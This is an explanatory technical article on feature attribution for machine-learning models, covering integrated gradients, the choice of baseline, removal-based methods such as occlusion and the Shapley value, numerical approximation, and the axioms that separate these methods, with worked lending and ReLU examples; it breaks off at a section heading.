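# Integrated gradients and removal-based attribution: axioms, baselines and differences

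## What a feature attribution is and why it needs a reference point

Feature attribution explains a single output of a machine-learning model. It gives each feature of the input, such as a pixel, a word or an entry on an application form, a number for how much it contributed to the output. Developers use these numbers to debug models, and a doctor might use them to see which part of a scan led to a suggested diagnosis. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduced integrated gradients, which computes these numbers by adding up the model's slopes between a reference input and the actual input. Removal-based methods, which include occlusion and the Shapley value, take features away and record how the output changes. Both kinds of method need a reference, for a reason that can be seen even in models small enough to work through by hand.

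### Slopes and contributions

For attribution, a model is a function f that takes a list of numbers x = (x1, ..., xd), one per feature, and returns a single number f(x). An image classifier returns a score for each class, so the person asking for an explanation first picks a class, and f(x) is usually that class's logit, the raw score before the network converts its scores into probabilities. The function can be a deep network, a collection of decision trees or anything else, and the survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) assumes nothing about its internals unless a method needs slopes. The explained input is the particular input whose output needs explaining. An attribution for it is a list of d numbers, positive where a feature raised the output and negative where it lowered it. These numbers describe only the model, so a bank can use them to see how income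 moved a credit score, but not to learn whether a higher income makes people repay.

The gradient of f at x is a list of slopes, one per feature, each measuring how fast the output would rise if that feature increased slightly and the others stayed fixed. Because a slope is a rate rather than the amount a feature contributes, slopes and contributions can rank features in opposite orders. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with a model that predicts an investor's capital in ten years from two investments, C = 1.05 × x1 + 10 × x2. The slopes are 1.05 and 10, so the next dollar should go into the second investment. But for an investor who put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, the model predicts $115,000, of which $105,000 comes from the first investment and $10,000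 from the second (the paper misprints the last figure as $1,000).

The split of the $115,000 multiplies each coefficient by the value of its feature. Sundararajan and colleagues note that practitioners routinely do this when they debug linear models. The method implicitly uses zero as its reference point: the first investment contributed $105,000 in the sense that the total would have been $105,000 lower with nothing invested there. This reference is easy to overlook because zero is an obvious point of comparison for money.

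It is less obvious elsewhere. Take an invented lender that scores loan applications with a linear formula and accepts anyone who reaches 40:

score = 20 + 6 × income + 2 × history − 5 × debt

Income and debt are in tens of thousands of dollars, and history is the length of the applicant's credit record in years. An applicant with an income of $40,000, three years of history and $50,000 of debt scores 25, and the lender rejects the application. Multiplying each coefficient by the feature's value gives +24 for income, +6 for history and −25 for debt. These add up to 5, the difference between the applicant's score and the 20 that the formula gives someone with no income, credit record or debt. Molnar, in *Do Linear Models Create Good Explanations?*, calls this all-zero case usually artificial and meaningless. Here it is also misleading, because income appears to be the applicant's main strength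 even if nearly everyone else who applied earns more.

The position of zero can also depend on an arbitrary choice about how to record the data. Suppose the lender stores the year the applicant opened a first account instead of the length of the credit record. In 2026 the formula becomes 4072 + 6 × income − 2 × year − 5 × debt, and every applicant gets the same score as before. But coefficient times value for the credit record changes from +6 to −4,046, because the implicit point of comparison is now a person who opened an account in the year 0.

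Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, did much the same to a neural network that recognises handwritten digits. The first network took pixel values from 0 to 1. They made a second that took values from −1 to 0, adjusting the constants in its first layer to cancel the shift. The two networks gave the same output for every image and had the same gradients, but multiplying gradient by input, the natural extension of coefficient times value, produced different heatmaps.

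### Compared with what?

Stating the comparison solves this problem. Sundararajan and colleagues argue that when people blame a cause for an outcome, they consider, at least implicitly, what would have happened without it. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) draws on a review by Miller, who found that people explain an event by answering a question of the form "Why P rather than Q?", where Q is something that did not happen. For example, "Why did this application score 25?" is incomplete until we add a comparison, as in "Why did it score 25 when the average application scores 60?"

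The baseline, written x', is the reference input that plays the role of Q. For a linear model, the contribution of a feature is its coefficient times the difference between its value in x and its value in x'. *Explainable Linear and Generalized Linear Models by the Predictions Plot* (Rousseeuw, 2024) uses this form with the average of each feature as the reference, and applies it to German loan applications to show why a particular person's predicted chance of success was high or low. Using a baseline also solves the bookkeeping problem. If the average applicant has ten years of history, the rejected applicant's shorter record lowers the score by 14 points, whether the lender stores the length of the history (3 years against 10) or the year it began (2023 against 2016).

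For the rejected applicant, three baselines give three attributions:

| Baseline | Baseline's score | Income | History | Debt | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All features zero | 20 | +24 | +6 | −25 | +5 |
| Average applicant ($50,000 income, 10 years, $20,000 debt) | 60 | −6 | −14 | −15 | −35 |
| Applicant at the pass mark ($40,000 income, 8 years, $40,000 debt) | 40 | 0 | −10 | −5 | −15 |

In every row the contributions add up to f(x) − f(x'), the output at the explained input minus the output at the baseline. This property is called completeness. It fixes only the total, and the meaning of each contribution depends on the baseline. For example, income helps the applicant in the first row, hurts in the second and makes no difference in the third.

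American lending rules allow this choice. A lender that turns someone down has to give the principal reasons, and *Comment for 1002.9*, the official commentary from the US consumer finance regulator (the CFPB), describes two acceptable ways for a lender with a scoring system to find them. The lender may look for the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average for people at or just above the pass mark, or furthest below the average for all applicants. In the table, the first way would put credit history at the top of the list and the second would put debt there, and both reasons would be true.

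The same effect appears with real lending data. In *The Explanation Game*, Merrick and Taly (2019) trained a model on data from the loan company Lending Club to predict whether a borrower would default, and asked why it gave a risk score of 0.28 to a high-income borrower whose application it would reject. When they compared the borrower with all applications, whose average score was 0.14, the number of recently opened accounts contributed 0.10, while credit score, income and debt-to-income ratio each rounded to 0.00. When they compared the borrower with accepted applications only, whose average score was 0.05, recently opened accounts still contributed the most, at 0.11, but the other three contributed 0.02, 0.02 and 0.03. Someone who saw only the first comparison would conclude that these three had nothing to do with the rejection.

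Attributions for nonlinear models also depend on the baseline, but in a less transparent way. Sarpong and Commey give a very small example, f(x1, x2) = x1 × x2 at the input (1, 1). With the baseline (0, 0), integrated gradients and the Shapley value both attribute half of the output of 1 to each feature. With the baseline (1, 0), only the second feature differs from its baseline value, so it receives the full 1. Changing the first feature's baseline value therefore also changes the second feature's attribution, which cannot happen in a linear model.

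### Two ways of making the comparison

If the lender replaces its formula with a neural network, there are no longer fixed coefficients to multiply by, because the slopes vary from applicant to applicant. Looking only at the slope at the explained input can also mislead. If the score stops rising once income passes $80,000, someone who earns $120,000 has a slope of zero for income, even though income may be what raised their score above the pass mark.

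Path methods deal with this by changing all the features gradually and adding up each feature's contribution along the way. For example, we can move from the average applicant in the table to the rejected one in a hundred equal steps. After the first step, the imaginary applicant earns $49,900, has 9.93 years of history and owes $20,300. At each step, we multiply the network's slope for income by the small change in income and add the result to a running total for income. We do the same for history and debt, and the three totals are the attribution. Integrated gradients is this procedure along a straight line with infinitely small steps. Other paths from the baseline to the explained input give other path methods.

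The other family removes features and measures the change in the output. It doesn't need slopes, only the ability to run the model on altered inputs. But a network built for three inputs cannot score an applicant with only two, so removing the debt in practice means replacing it with another figure. That figure can come from a single baseline, such as the average applicant's $20,000, or from other people in the data. Under the old formula, changing the debt to $20,000 would raise the rejected applicant's score from 25 to 40, so the actual debt accounts for −15. Occlusion replaces one feature at a time and leaves the rest of the input unchanged. The Shapley value also removes features in combination and averages the results, which matters when the effect of debt depends on income. The textbook chapter *Shapley Values* does this for a model of apartment prices. To remove the effect of a cat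 ban, it replaces the apartment's pet policy with that of another apartment drawn at random. The reference is then the whole dataset, which the chapter warns readers to choose with care.

On a linear model, both families attribute to each feature its coefficient times the difference between its input and baseline values. Following the slope from the baseline to the input gives this product because the slope is constant, and swapping the input value for the baseline value changes the output by the same amount. Ancona and colleagues proved that integrated gradients, occlusion and three related methods give the same attributions on linear models when they all use a baseline of zero.

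### Why there is no answer key

Anyone can check an attribution for the lender's original formula by eye, but nobody has a list of correct contributions for a large network. Kindermans and colleagues describe this difficulty as circular, since knowing the true answer would require full insight into how the model reaches its decision, and people use attribution methods because they lack that insight. Nine years later, *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) still gives the missing ground truth as the reason explanations are harder to evaluate than predictions.

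Human judgement is a poor guide to whether an attribution is correct. One common test has people draw boxes around the objects in photographs and then measures how much of the attribution falls inside the boxes. Sundararajan and colleagues show a picture of a cabbage butterfly for which integrated gradients also highlights the leaf. If the network uses the leaf to recognise the butterfly, the highlighting outside the box is correct but lowers the score. An attribution that looks wrong may come from a faulty method or from a faithful method applied to a model that relies on unexpected features, and one cannot tell which from the picture alone. Ancona and colleagues add that people tend to favour explanations that match their expectations over those that may reflect the network more closely.

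Researchers have therefore built artificial cases in which they know the answer or can reasonably assume it. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) distinguishes two meanings of "the answer": the features that determine the correct label in the data, and the features that influence the model's prediction, whatever the model has learned. Most evaluations are concerned with the second. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) places geometric shapes on crowded backgrounds from *Where's Waldo?*. The backgrounds carry no information about the class, so an attribution that highlights them is very probably wrong, but this is still an inference about the network from the data. *XAI-Units* (2025) avoids this inference by pairing its datasets with models whose formulas are fully known and deriving the correct attributions from those formulas. It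 must still calculate them relative to a baseline, which is zero unless otherwise stated.

So complete knowledge of a model is not enough to determine a unique attribution. The lender's formula was fully known, and it still gave three attributions. Fixing the baseline is not always enough either. In the product example with the baseline (0, 0), the output stays at 0 until both features have moved, and the formula doesn't determine how to divide the resulting 1 between them. Giving each feature half seems right because the two play identical roles, but that split comes from a principle of fair division, and no experiment on the model could have measured it.

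Much of the argument over attribution methods came to rest on principles of this kind, called axioms. Sundararajan and colleagues turned to them after finding that no empirical test they could think of would separate a misbehaving method from a misbehaving model or from the side effects of altering the data. Researchers using this approach list properties that any acceptable attribution should have, such as completeness, or a contribution of zero for a feature that the function ignores, and then prove which methods have them. If only one method has them all, it can be chosen without knowing the correct attributions in advance. Sarpong and Commey conclude that when two methods disagree, asking which one is correct is usually ill-posed and amounts to asking which axioms one prefers. That seems right for the product example, where reasonable people could divide the 1 differently. It is less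 persuasive for a method that gives credit to a feature the model never uses, because hardly anyone would defend that as a matter of preference.

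## How integrated gradients is defined and computed

The plain gradient has the opposite fault: it can give no credit to a feature that matters, as with the applicant who earned $120,000. Sundararajan and colleagues reduce the problem to a network that has one input and one ReLU, a standard component that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero:

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

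The output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, and stays at 1 for larger x. With a baseline of 0 and an explained input of 2, the output is 1 higher than at the baseline. This increase must be due to x, the model's only feature. But the slope at x = 2 is zero, so the gradient and gradient times input both give x an attribution of zero.

Researchers call this flattening saturation, and it also occurs in large trained networks. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) plots the correct-class output of Inception V4, an image classifier, as the input changes gradually from the baseline image to a photograph. The output rises early, then levels off and barely changes near the end. Explaining the logit instead of the class probability helps a little, because a probability has to flatten as it approaches 1. *From Baselines to Transport Geodesics* (2026) uses logits for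 this reason. Using logits cannot help with flattening inside the network, as in the ReLU example.

In that example, the slope is 1 from 0 to 1 and 0 from 1 to 2, so its average is 1/2. Integrated gradients multiplies this average by the distance of 2, which gives x an attribution of 1, equal to the whole change in the output.

### The formula and its derivation

With several features, the straight line from the baseline to the explained input consists of the points x' + α(x − x'), where α runs from 0 to 1. At α = 0.5, every feature is halfway between its baseline value and its actual value. The attribution for feature i is

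IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x'ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ(x' + α(x − x')) dα

Here ∂f/∂xᵢ is the slope of the output with respect to feature i, and the integral is the average of that slope along the line. The formula therefore has the same form as the attribution for a linear model, which is the coefficient times the feature's difference from the baseline, but with the average slope replacing the coefficient. *Explainable Learning with Gaussian Processes* (2024) motivates the method this way.

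To derive the formula, follow the output along the line and call it g(α) = f(x' + α(x − x')). As α increases, all the features move at once, and the chain rule of calculus adds up their effects:

dg/dα = Σᵢ ∂f/∂xᵢ × (xᵢ − x'ᵢ)

Each term is a slope times a speed. The slope is the change in output per unit of the feature, and the speed is the change in the feature per unit of α. The speed is xᵢ − x'ᵢ because the feature covers that distance as α goes from 0 to 1. For example, credit history has a speed of −7 years on the path from the lender's average applicant to the rejected one. A feature with the same value in both inputs has a speed of zero, so its attribution is zero whatever its slope. Integrating a feature's term from α = 0 to α = 1 gives IGᵢ.

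Completeness follows from integrating both sides of the equation from 0 to 1. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, the left side becomes g(1) − g(0), which is f(x) − f(x'). The right side becomes the sum of the attributions.

The same reasoning works for any other path from the baseline to the input. If γ(α) is the position on the path, with γ(0) = x' and γ(1) = x, the attribution for feature i is

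∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ(γ(α)) × dγᵢ/dα dα

The speed dγᵢ/dα is now inside the integral because it can vary along the path. On the straight line it is constant, and taking it outside the integral gives the earlier formula. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method and Extensions to Internal Neuron*, require only that the path be continuous and consist of smooth pieces, so it may have corners. Completeness holds for all these paths by the fundamental theorem for line integrals, which states that integrating a function's gradient along a path gives the difference between its values at the two ends. The choice of path affects only how much of that difference is attributed to each feature. Sundararajan and colleagues prefer the straight line because it is the simplest path and treats interchangeable features alike.

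### A worked example

Take f(x1, x2) = x1² × x2, with baseline (0, 0) and explained input (2, 3). The output rises from 0 to 12. At position α on the line, x1 is 2α and x2 is 3α. The slope for x1 is 2 × x1 × x2 = 12α², and the slope for x2 is x1² = 4α². The average of α² between 0 and 1 is 1/3, so the average slopes are 4 and 4/3. Multiplying each by the distance its feature travels gives

IG1 = 2 × 4 = 8

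IG2 = 3 × 4/3 = 4

These add up to 12, as completeness requires. Gradient times input multiplies the inputs by the slopes at the end of the line, which are 12 and 4, and gives 24 and 12. These add up to 36, three times the output, because the final slopes are three times the average slopes along the line.

The 2:1 split comes from the exponents. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) shows that when a model multiplies powers of the features' distances from the baseline, integrated gradients divides the product among the features in proportion to their exponents. The sizes of the features don't affect the split, so at the input (1, 12), where the output is again 12, the attributions are again 8 and 4.

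A different path would give a different split. If x1 moves first, from 0 to 2, while x2 stays at 0, the output remains 0 during this stage, and x2 gets the full 12 when it moves. If x2 moves first, x1 gets the full 12.

### Replacing the integral with a sum

Nobody can solve the integral by hand for a large network, so software takes a finite number of steps, as in the lender example. Sundararajan and colleagues use the slope at the end of each of m equal steps:

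IGᵢ ≈ (xᵢ − x'ᵢ) × (1/m) × Σₖ ∂f/∂xᵢ(x' + (k/m)(x − x')), for k = 1, ..., m

Each point requires one gradient calculation. Backpropagation, the procedure that developers also use to train networks, returns the slopes for all features together, so the number of gradient calculations depends on the number of steps and not on the number of features. For the worked example, the sums come out as follows:

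| Calculation | x1 | x2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact integral | 8 | 4 | 12 |
| 4 steps, slope at the end of each | 11.25 | 5.63 | 16.88 |
| 4 steps, slope at the middle of each | 7.88 | 3.94 | 11.81 |
| 100 steps, slope at the end of each | 8.12 | 4.06 | 12.18 |

The slope in this example grows along the line, so the slope at the end of each step is higher than the step's average, and a four-step sum that uses these end slopes overshoots by 41%. Four midpoint steps use the same number of gradient evaluations and come within 2%, because the lower slopes before each midpoint roughly offset the higher slopes after it. On smooth functions, doubling the number of steps roughly halves the error of a sum that uses one end of each step, and cuts the error of a midpoint sum to about a quarter. *Riemann Sum Optimization for Accurate Integrated Gradients Computation* (2024) derives an error bound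 that grows with the rate at which the slope changes and with the square of the step length. It then chooses the sampling points to minimize this bound, instead of spacing them evenly.

Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps were enough to approximate the integral within 5%, though their highly nonlinear translation system took 100 to 1,000. The worked example needs 31 end-of-step samples to come within 5%. They recommend using completeness to check the approximation, by comparing the sum of the attributions with f(x) − f(x') and increasing the number of steps if the two are too far apart. In recent work on language models, *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) uses 20 points, whereas *XU-RS* (2026) uses 512 points for 123 of its reference inputs and 2,048 for the other five.

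The completeness check can miss errors in individual attributions because they can cancel out in the total. *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (2026) proves that the gap the check measures is exactly the numerical error in the total. For example, f(x1, x2) = x1² − x2² with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1) has exact attributions of 1 and −1. A single step, with the gradient taken at its end, gives 2 and −2. These add up to the correct total of 0, so they pass the check even though both are double their correct values.

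Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, found large errors of this kind by computing integrated gradients exactly. A network whose only nonlinear components are ReLUs is piecewise linear, so the line from baseline to input divides into a finite number of segments, each with a constant gradient. Their algorithm finds where each segment begins and ends. Summing one gradient per segment, weighted by the segment's length, then gives the exact integral. In the saturation example, the segments from 0 to 1 and from 1 to 2 contribute 1 and 0. On three networks for CIFAR10, a standard collection of small photographs, they compared the exact attributions with sums that used enough steps to pass the completeness check. The average errors were 25%, 24% and 45%.

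The exact calculation took about 2,600 to 14,000 gradients per image, depending on the network, but sums of 137 to 269 steps were enough on average to stay within 5% of it, excluding images that needed more than 1,000 steps. Averaging the slopes at the two ends of each step reduced the average to between 92 and 223 steps, although it was less accurate for some images. So the original range of 20 to 300 steps was reasonable for these networks, but passing the check was weak evidence that a particular number was enough. Sotoudeh and Thakur suggest running the exact method on a test set first and choosing the number of steps from the results. Doubling the number of steps and seeing whether individual attributions change takes less computation, and would expose the error in the x1² − x2² example.

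### Where the definition breaks down

Integrated gradients works only if the slopes along the line account for all of the change in the output, and in a decision tree they account for none of it. Suppose a tree gives applicants 20 points if their income is below $50,000 and 60 points otherwise. Its output is flat except for a jump at the threshold. If the baseline income is below the threshold and the applicant's is above it, income raises the score by 40 points but gets an attribution of zero. Gradient-boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many trees, have the same problem. *Generalized Integrated Gradients* (Merrill, Ward and colleagues, 2019) states that integrated gradients does not apply to them, and extends the method to also assign credit for jumps, including in systems that combine trees with neural networks.

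The output of a ReLU network is continuous, but its slopes jump in some places. This is usually harmless, because the straight line from baseline to input crosses those places at isolated points, which add nothing to an integral. The exception is a line that runs along such a place. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn give the example of f(x1, x2) = max(x1, x2) with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1). The two features are equal everywhere on this line, and the maximum has no well-defined slopes where they are equal, so integrated gradients is undefined. The original statement of completeness fails to exclude this case, because it requires only a continuous function whose slopes are discontinuous on a set of measure zero. The diagonal meets that condition because it has zero area in the plane, yet it makes up the entire path. For integrated gradients to be defined, the slopes must exist almost everywhere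 on the path itself.

Software usually returns attributions anyway, because it gives ReLU a slope at its corner by convention, typically zero. The attributions then depend on how the programmer wrote the function. With a slope of zero, computing the maximum as ReLU(x1 − x2) + x2 gives all the credit to x2, while the equivalent ReLU(x2 − x1) + x1 gives it all to x1.

Attributions can also be unstable when the line runs close to a corner. Lundstrom and colleagues use f(x1, x2) = |x2 − x1| with baseline (0, 0). At the input (1, 1.01) the attributions are −1 and 1.01, and at (1, 0.99) they are 1 and −0.99. The output is 0.01 in both cases, but the attribution for x1 changes by 2, and it would still change by 2 if the two values of x2 were closer to 1, with one on each side. Integrated gradients can therefore fail to be Lipschitz continuous for ReLU networks, meaning that no fixed multiple of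 the change in input limits the change in attribution. The function |x2 − x1| is Lipschitz continuous, so a model with stable outputs can have unstable attributions.

Integrated gradients also has a proven guarantee for smoother models. If the gradient is Lipschitz continuous with constant L, and the slope for feature i never exceeds M in size, then the attribution for feature i is Lipschitz continuous with a constant of at most M + (rᵢ/2) × L, where rᵢ is the width of the feature's range. ReLU networks do not meet the gradient condition, but a copy that replaces ReLU with a smooth approximation does. The usual choice is softplus, ln(1 + exp(βz))/β, which gets closer to ReLU as β grows.

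Lundstrom and Razaviyayn prove that replacing every ReLU in a network with softplus gives integrated gradients that approach those of the original network as β goes to infinity. The proof requires all but a negligible part of the line to lie where the original network is locally smooth and the smoothed network's slopes converge to the original's. The maximum does not meet this condition when the line runs along the diagonal. Its smoothed version gives each feature half the change in output at every value of β, but the theorem does not establish this split for the maximum itself, even though it seems natural. Smoothing also makes the sum easier to compute. *Explaining Explanations* (2020) proves that for a one-layer softplus network, a lower β reduces the number of points needed for a given accuracy. However, the attributions then describe the smoothed network, which differs slightly from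 the original.

### Text

A language model first converts each token, a word or part of a word, into an embedding, which is a long list of numbers. Integrated gradients can follow a line from baseline embeddings to the actual ones because the network's later computations are differentiable. It cannot follow a path through the words themselves, since there is no word 30% of the way from "bad" to "good".

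This gives an attribution for every number in every embedding. Adding up each token's signed attributions gives one score per token and preserves completeness, because the total stays the same. For images, people often add up the attributions for each pixel's red, green and blue values in the same way. *Real Images, Worse Judgments* (2026) follows this procedure for models that take both text and images. Its baseline replaces the user's text with padding tokens, which normally only fill empty space, and the image with a black one, but keeps the template around the text. Its case study reports the absolute value of each score as a share of the sum of these absolute values, so the reader can't tell which tokens raised the output and which lowered it.

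For text, Sundararajan and colleagues set the baseline embeddings to zero. They acknowledge that this is not a valid input, but argue that training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings, so zero represents a word of no importance. For translation, they zeroed every embedding except those of the start and end markers, and found that the German "morgen" was attributed mostly to the English "morning". *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025) lists the mask token, the padding token and the average embedding as alternatives. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) uses the mask token because its model saw masked words throughout training. It notes that ordinary next-token models have learned no such marker for missing information.

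Even with a familiar baseline, the points between it and the input are not the embeddings of real words. *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models* (2021) proposes a path that stays near real words. Another variant, sequential integrated gradients, calculates each word's score with a separate baseline in which a mask replaces only that word. By completeness, the signed scores for the word's embedding must then add up to the change in output when the mask replaces the word. Occlusion gives the same number with only two runs of the model.

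### Neurons inside the network

The chain rule can also divide the change in output among the neurons of a hidden layer. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, define the conductance of a hidden neuron y as the part of the integrated gradients that passes through it:

Conductance(y) = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x'ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂y × ∂y/∂xᵢ dα

The first slope measures how the neuron affects the output, and the second measures how feature i affects the neuron. The conductances of all the neurons in any one layer add up to f(x) − f(x'), the change in the output.

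Conductance handles saturation in hidden neurons the way integrated gradients handles it in input features. Suppose a hidden neuron computes y = 2x and the output is the smaller of y and 1 (the paper prints "max", but the example only works with the minimum). At x = 1, the output no longer changes with y, so its gradient with respect to y is zero. The neuron's conductance from a baseline of x = 0 is still 1, because the output rose from 0 to 1 with y over the first half of the path.

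Dhamdhere and colleagues used conductance to rank the filters of an Inception image classifier, where a filter is a group of neurons that respond to the same pattern in different parts of the image. They then switched off the highest-ranked filters until the classifier changed its answer. Across 100 photographs, this took an average of 3.7 of the 5,484 filters, and only three photographs needed more than ten. When they ranked filters by a competing measure, which averages the neuron's slope but ignores how much its activity changes, switching off the top ten changed the answer for only five photographs. A simpler measure, slope times activity, matched the effect of removing single filters better than conductance did, with a correlation of 0.92 against 0.79. They argue that this comparison is biased towards the simpler measure, because removing one filter at a time is much like measuring a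 slope.

*Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance* (2018) shows that conductance is a path method. When the input moves along a straight line, the hidden layer's activity follows a path that is usually curved, and conductance integrates the gradients along that path. An alternative is to integrate along a straight line between the layer's activity at the baseline and at the input. *Temporally-Resolved Token Attribution Reveals the Generation Dynamics of Diffusion Language Models* (2026) does this to measure how each prompt token affects models that write by gradually filling in masked text.

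The two approaches can disagree, for example when a single input x goes from 0 to 1, two hidden neurons have activities x² and x, and the output is their product. Conductance integrates along the curve that the hidden activities trace as x increases, and attributes 2/3 to the first neuron and 1/3 to the second. Integrating along a straight line between the same endpoints attributes 1/2 to each. Both pairs add up to 1, the change in the output, so completeness cannot be used to choose between them.

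In *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution*, Liu, Ganguli and colleagues (2026) extend the division to whole routes through the network, from one input feature through one neuron in each layer to the output. A route's contribution is the product of the slopes along it, integrated over the straight line from baseline to input. The contributions of all routes through a neuron add up to its conductance, and those of all routes that start at an input feature add up to its integrated gradients. Their largest test network had about 10²⁸ routes, so they developed an algorithm that finds the strongest ones without listing the rest.

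In a small network that recognises handwritten digits, one neuron was highly active for images of a 3 but contributed little to the score for 3. Some of the 16,384 routes from it through the later layers made strong positive contributions and others made strong negative ones, which largely cancelled out. A conductance near zero can therefore mean either that a neuron has little influence or that its positive and negative effects cancel.

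## Which axioms integrated gradients satisfies and whether they single it out

Completeness holds for every path between the baseline and the input being explained, so it gives no reason to prefer the straight line. Sundararajan and colleagues argued in 2017 that only path methods satisfy four basic axioms, and that integrated gradients is the only path method that treats interchangeable features alike. Both arguments had gaps, which other researchers have since closed by adding axioms. The case for integrated gradients now depends on whether those added axioms make sense for a machine-learning model.

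### Eight axioms

The 2017 paper uses the first six axioms in the table. The last two come from economics, and *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2020) applies them to models.

| Axiom | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (a) | If the input and the baseline differ in one feature and have different outputs, that feature gets a non-zero attribution | Two applicants differ only in debt and get different scores, so debt must get an attribution |
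| Sensitivity (b), or dummy | A feature that never affects the output gets zero | The lender's formula ignores shoe size |
| Implementation invariance | Models with the same output for every input get the same attributions | One program computes 2x + 2x and another computes 4x |
| Completeness | Attributions add up to f(x) − f(x') | The score rises from 20 to 25, so they add up to 5 |
| Linearity | A weighted sum of models gets the same weighted sum of their attributions | A lender averages two models that attribute 4 and 10 to income, so income gets 7 |
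| Symmetry preservation | If swapping two features never changes the output, and they have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline, they get equal attributions | x1 × x2 at (1, 1) with baseline (0, 0) gives each feature half |
| Affine scale invariance | Changing a feature's unit or zero point throughout leaves the attributions unchanged | A temperature gets the same attribution in Celsius and Fahrenheit |
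| Proportionality | If the output depends only on the sum of the features and the baseline is zero, attributions are proportional to the features' values | (x1 + x2)³ at (5, 1) gives 180 and 36 |

Integrated gradients satisfies all eight axioms under mild conditions on the model. It uses only the function's slopes, so the implementation doesn't matter and a feature the function ignores gets zero. The slope of a sum is the sum of the slopes, which gives linearity. If two features start at the same value and end at the same value, they stay equal along the straight line between, where a function symmetric in them has equal slopes for both. Converting debt from dollars to thousands of dollars divides the distance by 1,000 and multiplies the slope by 1,000, so their product stays the same. If the output depends only on the sum of the features, all features have the same slope at every point,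 so their attributions differ only when they change by different amounts. None of the axioms determines which baseline to use.

Lerma and Lucas (2021), in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, point out that a continuous function can violate completeness even if it has only one feature and has a slope almost everywhere on the path. Cantor's staircase, for example, rises continuously from 0 to 1 but has a slope of zero almost everywhere, so integrating its slope gives 0 instead of 1. Lerma and Lucas prove that completeness holds if the function is also Lipschitz continuous, as common deep networks are on a bounded range of inputs.

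### Methods that break an axiom

The plain gradient violates sensitivity (a), as the saturation example showed. LIME explains an output by fitting a simpler model to the network's behaviour near the input. It can also violate sensitivity (a), because the network's output may be flat throughout that neighbourhood.

Guided backpropagation and deconvolutional networks break it in another way. Both pass a signal backwards from the output to the features, much as a gradient calculation does, but discard negative signals at each ReLU. Sundararajan and colleagues test them on the network

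f(x1, x2) = ReLU(ReLU(x1) − 1 − ReLU(x2))

With x1 fixed at 3, raising x2 from 0 to 1 lowers the output from 2 to 1, so the signal sent back to x2 is negative. Both methods discard this signal and give x2 an attribution of zero, even though only x2 changed.

DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) get around flat regions by taking large steps instead of measuring slopes at a point. DeepLIFT records each component's activity at the baseline and at the explained input. It then replaces the component's slope with a ratio, the change in its output divided by the change in its input, which Sundararajan and colleagues call a discrete gradient. In the saturation example this gives x the correct attribution of 1. But the method breaks implementation invariance, which a second network makes clear:

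g(x1, x2) = ReLU(ReLU(x1 − 1) − ReLU(x2))

The two networks have the same output for every input. When x1 is at least 1, they perform the same subtraction. When it is below 1, both outputs are zero. With a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (3, 1), DeepLIFT nevertheless gives them different attributions:

| | Network f | Network g |
|---|---|---|
| Number entering the outer ReLU at the baseline | −1 | 0 |
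| Number entering the outer ReLU at the input | 1 | 1 |
| Output at the baseline and at the input | 0 and 1 | 0 and 1 |
| DeepLIFT's ratio for the outer ReLU | 1/2 | 1 |
| DeepLIFT's attributions for x1 and x2 | 1.5 and −0.5 | 2 and −1 |
| Integrated gradients for x1 and x2 | 1.5 and −0.5 | 1.5 and −0.5 |

LRP also gives the two networks different attributions.

Ordinary slopes avoid this problem because they obey the chain rule. Multiplying the slopes along each route through the network and adding the results gives the slope of the whole function, whatever the hidden steps are. Sundararajan and colleagues explain DeepLIFT's failure by saying that discrete gradients do not obey this rule. But their inequality has only one quantity at each step, so the intermediate changes cancel and the two sides are equal. The rule fails for discrete gradients when a component has several inputs that change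 at once. DeepLIFT then applies one ratio to all of them, and that ratio depends on where their sum started. In the example, the sum starts at −1 in one network and at 0 in the other only because the programmer subtracted the 1 at a different step.

Sundararajan and Najmi describe a similar failure in Deep SHAP, which applies the Shapley value one layer at a time. Suppose a network multiplies three features, all equal to 1, and the baseline is zero. If it multiplies x1 and x2 first, Deep SHAP gives them a quarter each and x3 a half. If it multiplies x2 and x3 first, they get a quarter each and x1 gets a half. Both attributions also break symmetry, because the three features have equal values and play the same role in the product.

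Implementation invariance matters in practice because a large network can often represent the same function with different parameters, and random initialization may determine which ones training reaches. The axiom is reasonable for explaining an output in terms of the input. But someone who wants to know how a particular network computes that output internally may prefer a method whose results can differ between two networks that compute the same function.

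### The argument from cost sharing

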